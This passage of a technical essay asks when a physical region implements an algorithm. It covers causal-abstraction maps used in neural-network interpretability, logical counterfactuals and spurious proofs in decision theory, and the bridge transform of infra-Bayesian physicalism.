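The proof therefore requires numbers of unlimited precision. In a digital world, each cell has only finitely many values, which could be too few for the translation. But a similar construction might still work in a region with far more states than inputs.

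### Searching for the maps

The proof does not show that anyone could find these translations, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They compared three kinds: using the neurons as they are, rotating or reflecting a layer's activations (a linear map), and transforming them with a reversible neural network (a non-linear map). They scored each translation by its *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

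One task was to compare two pairs, as the three-gate circuit does, but each item was a list of four numbers instead of a bit. The network had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the score for the three-gate algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which would usually suggest that the network no longer stores the two comparisons there in an accessible form. With non-linear maps, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the best non-linear maps scored over 80%.

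The maps failed for an algorithm that copies the first item into a variable and does everything else in one step. All three kinds scored about 50% on a question with two possible answers. With 1,000 training examples, the non-linear map could score over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never scored above 55%, even on its training examples. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to learn the function that the proof requires. Geiger and colleagues take the experiments to show that such maps are very hard to learn, which fits the results for this algorithm but not for the others.

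Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia suite, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and picks the other. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly weighted models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout. Linear maps scored close to 100% only once training had finished.

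This success comes partly from the score, which counts only runs with a swap. The definition of abstraction also requires the right answer when nobody intervenes, so a model that can't do the task doesn't implement the algorithm under any map, even if the score is 100%. In these cases the map itself has probably learned the task, a possibility that Sutter and colleagues raise even for linear maps.

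Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues avoids this problem because they trained each of two networks to use a known algorithm. Both algorithms check whether "(A and B) or (B and C)" is true. The first network's algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then joins them with "or". The second's computes "A or C", then joins it to B with "and". Linear maps scored almost perfectly for the algorithm each network used, but for the other algorithm they scored only about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly for both algorithms in both networks. So a sufficiently flexible map can fit equally well whether or not the network uses the algorithm being tested, even when a simpler map would fit the wrong algorithm worse.

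### Which maps to allow

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers in this field already use linear ones. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the standard method, which rotates the activations from two runs, swaps part of them and rotates back. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that also cannot enlarge the activations. One reason to use linear maps is that later parts of a network can easily use the information such maps can extract. In earlier work on the task of comparing two pairs, Geiger and others found the three-gate algorithm in a trained network after rotating a layer, but could not find it in groups of neurons.

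But the assumption that trained networks store information linearly is not always true. Small recurrent networks that learn to repeat sequences of symbols, for example, store them non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that linear maps may miss some of what a network does, while unrestricted maps let one find almost any computation in it. The assumption is even harder to justify for a world program, since nobody trained it and its cells may not hold quantities that one can sensibly rotate.

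Zaghw and colleagues identify a class of maps without assuming linearity. They start with fixed blocks and ask which changes of variables preserve every constructive abstraction built on them. They find that these are exactly the changes that rearrange the values within each block and then optionally move variables to new positions. This result is useful to someone who already knows the blocks, but a reasoner looking for a computer in a world program has to find them.

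Another response is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no map that worked for the random language model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one scored fairly high. Geiger and colleagues also emphasise generalisation. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the three-gate algorithm, we can expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too. We could not predict this from a map that relies on looking up old cases.

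An embedded reasoner has seen only part of its world's history, so it could fit a map to that part and check the map against what happens next. This test would expose many contrived maps, but it can't distinguish XOR from NAND, because they agree on the whole history.

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept the permissive definition. If we think of causal explanation as a guide to controlling a system, even a strange translation is enough, because every change we might make to the algorithm corresponds to an operation on the system with the matching result, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. On this view, the alternative circuit does implement the three-gate algorithm, but saying so explains little, and we need further conditions for a *good* explanation.

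This is a reasonable way to define a word, but it may not be enough for a reasoner looking for its own algorithm. The permissive definition does little harm if the reasoner cares only about what a region would output for each input, because the theorem already assumes that the outputs are right. But it is too permissive for a reasoner that also cares how the region produces them, for instance because it wants to find copies of its own intermediate thoughts, since almost any sufficiently large region with the right outputs would qualify.

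### What the low-level model has to supply

Geiger and colleagues define implementation as a relation between two causal models, so we need a causal model of a brain or a computer before we can say that it implements something. Getting one is easy for a neural network, because engineers can set any activation to any value and run the rest of the network. We don't have this low-level causal model for a deterministic world known only by its history.

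The two-cell device shows why a detailed history does not help identify the computation. Another world could have the same history of x and y but a rule that makes the cells differ whenever the NAND of s and the input is 1. In a third world, the program could read the values of x and y off a list. Under the same map from cells to s, the XOR program is an abstraction of the original world, the NAND program is an abstraction of the second, and neither is an abstraction of the third.

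Changing the map does not correct a wrong low-level model. The XOR, NAND and list programs can each be treated as a causal model with the variables s0 to s3. Applying all four mechanisms at once to each of the 16 possible settings of these variables gives 8 different results in the XOR model, 4 in the NAND model and 1 in the list model. A translation only relabels the settings, so it can't change these numbers, and no translation can turn one of these models into another.

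If every mechanism in the low-level model is a constant, every mechanism in any translation of it is a constant too. A recording of this kind therefore can't implement a gate under any translation, though in a larger world a translation might draw on dependencies elsewhere. Causal abstraction carries counterfactual support from the cells up to the computation but does not create any. Every intervention on the computation must correspond to an intervention on the cells, and the low-level model must determine the result.

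Interchange interventions do not avoid this requirement. They take their values from runs on other inputs, but a world program has no free inputs and only one run, so every swap would replace a value with itself. To learn anything, we have to put the cells in states that the world never enters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that unnatural activations in a neural network can set off "hidden pathways", parts of the network that are inactive in ordinary use, and so give a false picture of how it normally works. The frozen copies of Klara in Maudlin's machine are such pathways. We can compare an intervention on a neural network with what the network does on many ordinary inputs, but a world with a single history offers only one run for comparison.

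## Supposing that a computation had a different result

Causal abstraction needs a low-level model that already specifies what the cells would do in states they never enter. A *logical counterfactual* seems to avoid this requirement because it starts from the computation rather than the cells. We suppose that a fixed computation has a result other than its real one, for example that the XOR of 0 and 1 is 0, and consider what else would be different. If a region of the world runs the computation, what happens there should change too. So one might look for copies of an algorithm by supposing that its result were different and seeing which regions change.

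### Why decision theorists wanted them

Decision theorists also use logical counterfactuals to study how a deterministic agent should choose. Suppose such an agent knows its own code and has to choose between two actions. Which action the code returns is a mathematical fact, but to choose well the agent has to ask what would happen if the code returned the other one. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that defining a good decision precisely requires a theory of such counterfactuals, and that no satisfactory theory exists.

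The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates why we need to suppose that a computation had a different result. The two players are copies of one deterministic program. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Intervening on one player's physical action doesn't change the other's. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so defecting looks better whatever p is. But the copies can't choose differently. If we suppose that the *program* returned a different answer, both players' actions change together, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

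*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) calls this relation *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 when they add 6288 and 1048, even if they differ in design and neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because if the owner of one had bought a green calculator, the other would still be pink. An agent that follows functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a function. When it considers another choice, it supposes that everything else that depends on that function would also change, including the predictions of anyone who worked out in advance what it would do.

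### Anything follows from a contradiction

Supposing that a computation had a different result is difficult because a contradiction implies every statement in classical logic. The XOR of 0 and 1 is 1, so if it were also 0, then 0 would equal 1. We could then derive both that the one-bit device would have ended with s at 0 and that it would have ended with s at 1.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician who wondered what would follow if the theorem were false would have said that certain unusual elliptic curves exist. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, mathematicians can also conclude from its falsity that 1 = 2 and that the square root of 2 is rational. The earlier answer still seems more reasonable, although both start from the same impossible supposition.

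Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a *counterpossible*. The closest-world account of Stalnaker and Lewis makes all counterpossibles true. Timothy Williamson defends this result, but many philosophers find it hard to believe. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen 2026) contrasts two claims about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. If he had succeeded, we would have been surprised, but it seems false that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.

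Huang and Wen allow for such differences by adding impossible worlds, which they divide into layers. In some of these worlds, classical logic holds but another necessary truth fails. For example, gold might have atomic number 50 instead of 79, and we could still infer that it is a metal. In others, classical logic fails too, and each sentence gets its truth value separately, so "p" can be true while "p or q" is false. A function f selects the worlds relevant to each supposition. "If A were the case, C would be" is true at a world w when C holds in every world in f(w, A). One version of the logic also requires f to select at least one world for every supposition, so that no conditional is true merely because f selects no worlds.

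This stops the explosion, but f is an input to the logic. Huang and Wen impose only a few general constraints on it, and these do not determine which worlds it should select for "the XOR of 0 and 1 is 0". The logic therefore allows claims about what the device would have done in that case to be false, but it does not specify which ones are.

### The five-and-ten problem

Contradictions cause trouble even for an agent that doesn't set out to consider them. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own code and the code of its universe, which gives it whichever bill it takes. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If it finds none after a long search,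 it takes the $10.

The agent finds such a proof, even though it seems that none could exist. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof that the agent will find. The agent then takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. In that case, the first half of P is true because the universe pays out $5. The second half is true because the agent does not take the $10, and a material conditional with a false antecedent is true.
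3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can prove this too, since it only requires reading the two pieces of code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
5. The agent therefore proves P, given enough time, and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, though nothing in it is false. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That statement is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so more thinking does not correct the mistake.

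The order in which the agent searches for proofs affects its choice. An agent that tries short proofs first will take the $10 here, because it is easy to prove that the universe pays out what the agent takes. But if the universe did the same thing in a way that was harder to predict, the shortest proof might be the spurious one.

Even if no real agent can be certain of its own actions, this uncertainty often does not help, according to Demski and Garrabrant. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects the right path to go badly, because it would be damaged if it went right. If this is the only reason it keeps going left, its reasoning has gone wrong, even though all its probabilities are well defined.

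The agent could also be made to try each action now and then, at moments it can't predict, to learn what each action leads to. This works in many cases, but it shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A theft that nobody could have predicted might go unpunished, but an applicant with a settled plan to steal would not get the job.

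### What to hold fixed

Even if we find a way to stop contradictions from spreading, we still need to know which other facts change when we change one result. The post *Sketch: Validity Criterion for Logical Counterfactuals* points out that changes to a causal model can be local, but logical changes are not. If 2 + 2 were 5, nearly every other sum would be different, because we can rewrite nearly every sum so that it contains 2 + 2. To make the new sums consistent, we would have to change the axioms, and then we would no longer be talking about the same arithmetic.

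Even the one-bit device has this problem. Engineers often build an XOR gate from four NAND gates. If the old value of s is a and the input is b, the circuit does the following.

1. It computes n, the NAND of a and b.
2. It computes p, the NAND of a and n, and q, the NAND of b and n.
3. The new value of s is the NAND of p and q.

Now suppose that the XOR of 0 and 1 were 0. XOR is no longer a basic operation here, so at least one NAND result has to be different. If we change only one row of the NAND table, everywhere it is used, there are two ways to get this result.

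| Supposition | XOR of (0,1) | XOR of (0,0) | History of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| The NAND of (1,0) is 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| The NAND of (0,1) is 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

Both changes make the XOR of 0 and 1 equal 0, but they lead to different histories. We could also leave the NAND table alone and change only the output of the whole circuit, which would break the rule that a circuit's output follows from its parts. Soares and Fallenstein ask exactly which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned a different output, and are not sure the question has a meaningful answer.

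The post *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals* tries to provide a rule using a graph whose nodes are propositions and whose arrows are inferences, so that one could change a node and recompute whatever follows from it. But an inference may need several premises, and there may be several ways to infer the same proposition, which ordinary arrows can't represent. If we remove one inference to a true statement, we may still be able to infer it another way. The post says that the scheme is not workable as it stands and offers it as a basis for further work.

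### Proof-based decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to choose actions that needs no rule for what to hold fixed. It uses ordinary implication and arranges the search so that spurious proofs do no harm. Let A() be the agent's algorithm and E() a program that computes the outcome in the agent's world. The agent has finite lists of policies and possible outcomes.

1. Start with the best outcome, o.
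2. For each policy π, check whether Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers) proves "if A() = π, then E() = o".
3. If it does for some π, return that policy. If it does for none, go on to the next best outcome.
4. If no outcome works, return the first policy on the list.

They apply this to a blackmailer who has the agent's source code. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, but will release the virus only when confident that the agent would pay. The best outcome for the agent is to lose nothing. There is a proof that a policy of refusing leads to this outcome, so the agent refuses. There is no such proof for a policy of paying, because the blackmailer would predict the payment and release the virus.

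The approach is attractive for an embedded reasoner because nobody has to specify where the agent is. E() is a program for the whole environment, and any proof about what follows from A() = π has to account for the agent's copies and the predictions of its behaviour in that program. The drawback is that the procedure must determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can always do. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not provide a practical method.

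Explosion is again a problem when we apply the procedure to another algorithm. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and A() is a program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that A() is not Med, so it also proves "if A() = Med, the outcome is worth 3". The procedure may then recommend Med. Soares and Fallenstein ask, "Is a rock with the word 'Low' written on it an agent?" They wonder how complex an algorithm must be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it returned something else.

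The procedure does better when A() is the procedure itself. If Peano arithmetic proved that the procedure does not return π, it would also prove that π leads to the best outcome, and the procedure would then return π, contradicting the first proof. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof. In the five-and-ten problem, the procedure takes the $10. It acts only on a proof that an action leads to something good, whereas Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the $5 because it finds a proof that taking the $10 is bad.

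This protection covers only an agent's reasoning about its own choice. To test whether a region runs XOR, we must suppose a different result for a computation that anyone can carry out in one step. Peano arithmetic proves that the XOR of 0 and 1 is 1, so it also proves that if the result were 0, s would have been 0, that s would have been 1, and the same for any other value.

### Surgery on a graph of logical dependence

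Functional decision theory uses something like an intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent a model with variables for the results of mathematical functions as well as for physical events. One variable might represent the value of 6288 + 1048, and another represents the output of the agent's own decision procedure.

They would ideally like an operator that takes any logical sentence and updates the agent's beliefs to a scenario in which that sentence is true, but it isn't clear how to define one. They therefore assume that the agent already has a graph, G, that shows how a change in each variable affects the others. If P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what it has observed and V is the value of the outcome, the theory recommends the action

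FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The formula sets the variable for the procedure's output to each action a in turn, recomputes everything downstream of it in G, and selects the action with the highest expected value. Causal decision theory has the same form, but it sets the variable for the agent's physical action instead. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the graph has arrows from the decision function to both players' actions, so setting the function's output to "defect" makes both players defect.

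The edit causes no contradiction because it cuts the variable off from whatever normally determines it, just as holding s1 at 0 does. G is hard to determine, however. Scientists have good methods for inferring causal structure from observation and experiment but nothing comparable for logical structure, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They argue that the problem is more technical than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

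For a reasoner that wants to find copies of its algorithm, however, drawing the graph is most of the task. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could tell that its opponent runs the same algorithm if it has only a detailed model of the molecules involved. The opponent's program might be disguised or written in another programming language. The agent would also need to recognise opponents that are not perfect copies. An opponent might copy the agent 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, or it might act on a rough model of the agent without containing the agent's code.

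Recent work on agents that learn together also takes these relations as given. Meulemans and colleagues say that evaluating what would happen if an agent changed its behaviour requires assumptions. Classical game theory assumes that the other players' policies would stay the same, which can be wrong if the agents are similar. Meulemans and colleagues therefore specify how the agents and the environment may be functionally related, and define an equilibrium in which each agent responds as well as possible given those relations. With suitable relations, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

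### Conditioning on a result before anyone knows it

A reasoner that hasn't worked out a computation may consider several results possible. It could then ask what is likely given that the result is 0, as it would with any other uncertain fact. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues describe *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time.

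A logical inductor works like a betting market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the inductor's probability for the statement. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast and look for mispriced statements. For example, if the prices of a statement and its negation add up to less than $1, a trader can buy both and make a profit, whatever the statement means. A theorem prover gradually rules out possibilities. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, the market values shares across all the "worlds" consistent with the prover's output so far, so even statements the prover can never settle can have a price. A market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

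Until the prover rules out every world in which a statement A is false, the inductor has to hold some beliefs about those worlds. We can then compute the probability of another statement C given that A is false:

P(C | not A) = P(C and not A) / P(not A)

Garrabrant and colleagues think these beliefs are likely to be reasonable if the proof takes a long time to arrive, as it did with Fermat's last theorem, but they have no guarantee of this. In the limit, the inductor gives probability 0 to the theorem being false, and nothing in the theory ensures that probabilities conditional on such a statement make sense.

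This approach is also unhelpful for easy computations. A theorem prover settles the XOR of 0 and 1 almost immediately, and after that the price of "the XOR of 0 and 1 is 0" can only fall. If we used these conditionals to define implementation, whether a region runs an algorithm would depend on how much of the algorithm's result someone had worked out. An agent that finished the calculation would no longer have grounds to say which regions depend on it, even though the regions hadn't changed.

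### Alternatives to impossible worlds

Some people who work on this problem prefer to avoid logical counterfactuals. On a view called *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. Before the agent chooses, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary material conditionals to ask what follows if it takes each action. Proof-based decision theory works roughly like this. Once the agent knows what it did, every conditional about the other actions is vacuously true.

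On this view, spurious proofs remain a danger, and it is hard for one agent to judge another's decisions, because a faster observer may already know the answer to a calculation that the agent being judged hasn't finished. For the one-bit device, nonrealism implies that there is no fact about what s would have become with both bits at 0, so XOR and NAND differ only as descriptions of the device.

Another view, *policy-dependent source code*, keeps counterfactuals but changes the code along with the action. An agent's policy is its full mapping from observations to actions, and one program can't have two policies. Suppose a robot reads its own source code, finds that it is program A, and goes left. If it had gone right, it would have had a different program, B, and would have read B instead. This isn't contradictory, because A still returns "left" in that scenario, but the robot doesn't run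 A. The robot's programmers would also have had to write a different program, so the past would have been different, as on Dorr's account of counterfactuals.

The main objection is that there are many candidates for B, and the most plausible world in which the robot goes right may be very different from ours. Suppose the robot has chosen many times, and going left has always paid $10 while going right pays $5. A robot that goes right despite this might be most likely to exist in a world where going right usually pays $100. The real robot could then go right because doing so pays well in that other world. Defenders reply that a logical counterfactual is even stranger, since it requires a program that maximises money to choose the smaller amount. One could also limit the change by supposing B is identical to A except for this one action.

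The post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly builds alternative models by replacing parts of a model of the world, on the grounds that inconsistent models could not have been real. The forum thread *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals* proposes that an agent should imagine another agent, running a different algorithm, facing the same choice, instead of imagining its own algorithm returning something else. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a version of this idea and rejected it. If a predictor has worked out what the original algorithm would do, replacing the agent isn't enough. We also have to suppose that the predictor predicted the replacement's behaviour, which seems to require a logical counterfactual. The thread answers that we can replace the original algorithm everywhere, so that the predictor is predicting the new agent. But then we need to know everywhere that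 the original algorithm occurs.

### From dependence to implementation

Solving these problems would let us say what would have been different if an algorithm A had returned a different result. We could then define a region as implementing A if what happens in the region would have been different had A's result been different. The definition would apply in the same way to a calculator, a person with a pencil and a computer on the other side of the universe, without requiring us to put any of them into a state it never enters.

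The definition is too broad. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe who watches a calculator in Paris and writes down what it shows. If the sum had been different, the calculator would have shown a different result and the scribe would have written that down, so the scribe's notes also depend on the sum. But the scribe hasn't done any addition. In the same way, a recording of a real XOR device depends on XOR, because it copies what the device did. A machine that always does the opposite of what A recommends would likewise depend on A.

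This breadth is useful for making decisions, because an agent considering defecting wants to know everything that would be different, including the notes and predictions of people who have studied it. To find regions that run the agent's algorithm, we would need a further condition that excludes scribes and recordings. The natural candidate is that the region must also respond correctly in other states.

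### Finding the subprogram

The definition may also be circular. To find what would change if A returned something else, we have to put the new result wherever A occurs in the world, but the definition was supposed to tell us where A occurs. In the thread on non-logical counterfactuals, a commenter objects that finding these occurrences *is* the problem of logical counterfactuals, since A may occur many times in a larger program, in modified but logically equivalent forms.

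The commenter states the connection precisely for programs A and B that take no inputs. "A returns 1" provably implies "B returns 2" if and only if some program C, provably equivalent to B, returns 2 when we replace every exact copy of A in C with 1.

The thread's author replies that this allows far too much. Suppose that A returns 0 and an unrelated program B returns 5. Let C compute 5 − 3 × A. Since A returns 0, C returns 5 and is equivalent to B. If we replace A with 1, C returns 2. By changing the multiplier, we could make C return any other number, so this is explosion again in the form of a program. The author suggests a stricter rule under which we replace only those parts of B itself that are provably equivalent to A. If B has no such parts, its result stays the same.

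The stricter rule also fails for a world program, because a computation without free inputs has only one result and is equivalent to anything else with that result. "The XOR of 0 and 1" is provably equivalent to the number 1. If we replace everything in the list program that is equivalent to it with 0, the stored values 0, 1, 1, 0 become 0, 0, 0, 0. By this test, the list program depends on XOR, although it never computes XOR. We could require functions to match rather than single results, but then we would have to know which parts of the world program count as functions and what their inputs are.

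The commenter then asks what counts as a subprogram if the world is a grid of Game of Life cells. Such a world can contain computers that run their own programs, but the world's program consists of a starting grid and one short rule for updating the cells. A computer in the grid may calculate XOR a million times even though XOR never appears in the text of the world's program. A definition of "subprogram" in terms of cells would have to pick out both the computer and the parts of the programs it runs.

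The author agrees that this question is deep and unsolved but says that functional decision theory faces it too, since an agent using that theory would also have to find its decision function inside the grid. This is a fair defence of the proposal against its rival, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to *define* implementation by logical dependence, because they would need to answer the question before applying the definition.

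### Changing a state and changing a function

The subprogram problem does not arise for the XOR version of the one-bit device if we treat XOR as a basic operation that the program calls by name. We can then compare changes to a state with changes to the function. In the table, the first number in each pair is the old value of s and the second is the input.

| Change | History of s |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
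| Set s1 to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Suppose the XOR of (0,1) is 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Set s2 to 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Suppose the XOR of (1,0) is 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Suppose the XOR of (1,1) is 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Suppose the XOR of (0,0) is 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

Setting s1 to 0 initially has the same effect as supposing that the XOR of 0 and 1 is 0, because both make s1 and s2 equal 0. At the last step, the device again has s at 0 and an input of 1. XOR then gives 1 as usual if we changed only the state, but s ends at 0 if we changed the function, because the new result applies whenever the row (0,1) occurs, including in any other XOR gates in the world. For the row (1,0), changing the state and changing the function give the same history, because that row does not occur again.

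If we suppose that XOR gives a different result for (0,0), it becomes NAND, but nothing in the history changes because the device never uses that row. So logical dependence concerns only the rows that a run uses, while Chalmers's strong conditional requires every row to be right. The device depends on only three of XOR's four results. This fits Klein's proposal that implementation can cover some inputs and not others, but it means we can't say which gate the device is. With a larger algorithm, the device would depend on almost none of the rows.

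The unused row still affects how the history would change. When we supposed that the XOR of 0 and 1 was 0, the device reached step 1 with s at 0 and its next input was also 0, so we had to look up the unused row, (0,0). In the NAND program, the same supposition about the NAND of 0 and 1 gives 0, 0, 1, 0, because that program has a 1 in that row. In the list program, neither supposition changes anything. The answer to the logical counterfactual therefore depends on the program's code, just as it does for an intervention, and someone who knows only the history can't tell which of the three answers is right.

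## Uncertainty about computations as the source of counterfactuals

A reasoner that hasn't worked out a computation can consider each of its possible results without contradiction. A logical inductor loses this ability once a theorem prover settles the answer. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, avoids the loss by making uncertainty about computations part of the hypothesis about the world.

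Roughly, a world runs a program if the world would look different depending on the program's result. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy described a test for this. We suppose that the program outputs 0, then suppose that it outputs 1, and compare the physical world in the two cases. We can be sure that the world runs the program if the two cases look completely different, but not if they look the same.

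### A joint belief about physics and programs

A hypothesis in this theory covers two sets.

- Γ (gamma) is the set of *computational universes*. Each one assigns a result to every program under consideration. In one universe, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 returns 63, and in another it returns 16. Only one universe has all the right results, but a reasoner that hasn't done the calculations doesn't know which.
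- Φ (phi) is the set of states that the physical universe could be in, where a "state" can be an entire history. Each hypothesis brings its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

Some programs never halt and so have no result. Γ still assigns each of them a result, which does no harm because nobody will ever see evidence against it.

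The hypothesis is a *joint* belief about both sets. If you run a program without knowing what it will return, you are unsure about the result and about the number that will appear on the screen, but you expect the two to match. Kosoy told Filan that the method does not work without such links.

The belief also has to allow for *Knightian uncertainty*, which means using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Suppose a reasoner sees one bit a day and understands the pattern in the even-numbered bits but not in the odd ones. If it treats the odd bits as fair coin flips and they are not, all its hypotheses about the whole sequence are wrong, and it may not settle on the right beliefs about the even bits. A set of distributions lets it predict the even bits without assuming anything about the odd ones. An embedded reasoner always understands only part of its world, since it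 is smaller than that world. The reasoner judges each option by its worst expected loss across the distributions in the set.

Kosoy and Appel use *contributions*, which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. A belief Θ (theta) is a closed set of contributions on Γ × Φ. It contains every mixture of its members and every contribution smaller than a member.

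### The bridge transform

Θ links the results of programs to physical states. The *bridge transform* uses these links to work out which results the physical state fixes. It turns a belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x a physical state, into a belief about triples (y, α, x), where α is the set of computational universes that the physical state does not rule out. The computation 7 × 9 is *realised* if every universe in α gives 63, because the physical facts then fix the result, but not if some give 63 and others give 16.

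A contribution θ belongs to the transformed belief Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions.

1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ, where elΓ = {(y, α) : y ∈ α}
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ · (s × id)∗θ) ∈ Θ

Under Condition 1, θ gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α, so the actual results must be among those the physical state allows. Condition 2 describes a procedure.

- Use s to replace each y with another computational universe, and leave α and x as they are. This is (s × id)∗θ.
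- Discard the weight of every triple whose new y is not in α. This is the job of χ.
- Drop α from the triples that remain, so that they become pairs again. This is pr.
- Check that Θ contains the result.

In words, the reasoner must already have considered possible everything we can get by freely varying the results of programs while keeping the facts that physics fixes. A single triple (y, α, x) passes if y is in α and Θ allows x together with every member of α.

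Kosoy and Appel justify this definition mainly by its mathematical properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to a quantum world, says that allowing every function s does not feel fully principled. Γ consists of the results of separate programs, and an arbitrary s can scramble them regardless of which result belongs to which program. Even with 16 computational universes, there are 16¹⁶ such functions, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

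### Sixteen truth tables

For the one-bit device, we can treat each row of the gate's truth table as a program that returns one bit. Γ then has 2⁴ = 16 members, one for each possible two-input gate. Φ contains the eight histories of s that start at 0.

In the *gate world*, the reasoner believes that the device applies a truth table to the inputs 1, 0, 1, but has complete Knightian uncertainty about the truth table's contents. Given a history, the possible gates are those that would have produced it. The table below gives, for each history, the largest α that passes the test. As before, each row lists the old value of s first.

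| History of s | Gates left open | Rows realised |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | (0,1), (0,0) |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | (0,1), (0,0), (1,1) |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | (0,1), (0,0), (1,1) |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | (0,1), (1,0) |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |

The other two histories, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 0, can't occur, because the row (0,1) would have to give 0 at one step and 1 at another.

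The actual history, 0, 1, 1, 0, leaves two gates, XOR and NAND. They give the same output on every row except (0,0), so the other three rows are realised and (0,0) is not.

In the *list world*, the history is 0, 1, 1, 0 whatever the truth table is. All sixteen gates remain possible, and no row is realised. Mallah also denied that a replay implements the computation it replays, but had to assume real laws and other possible physical states. Here the same conclusion follows from the belief that the history does not depend on the gate.

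We also did not need a separate implementation map. In the two-cell version of the device, where s is 1 when the cells differ, the history of the cells rules out all but the same two gates, because the transform depends only on which physical histories go with which gates. Relabelling the states, as Putnam did with the rock, therefore does not change the result.

The set α can also record facts about the four rows together that don't settle any single row. Suppose a world's physical state fixes only whether the truth table contains an even number of 1s. This leaves eight gates. Each row is 0 in some of them and 1 in others, so no row is realised.

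To suppose that a program had a different result, we keep only the contributions that give no weight to any other result. If the row (0,1) gave 0, eight gates would remain, and the history in the gate world could be (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). If we also hold (1,0) and (1,1) at their actual results, only the first two histories remain. The XOR and NAND programs gave these two histories when we changed this row in their code. We get both because the hypothesis leaves (0,0) open. In the list world, the history stays the same. There is no explosion in either world because the reasoner treated every truth table as possible from the start.

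### When the reasoner already knows the result

Now suppose the hypothesis fixes the truth table as XOR. Θ no longer allows any other gate with any history, so the only α that passes is {XOR}.

| Belief about the truth table | Gate world | List world |
|---|---|---|
| Complete Knightian uncertainty | {XOR, NAND}, three rows realised | All sixteen gates, no rows realised |
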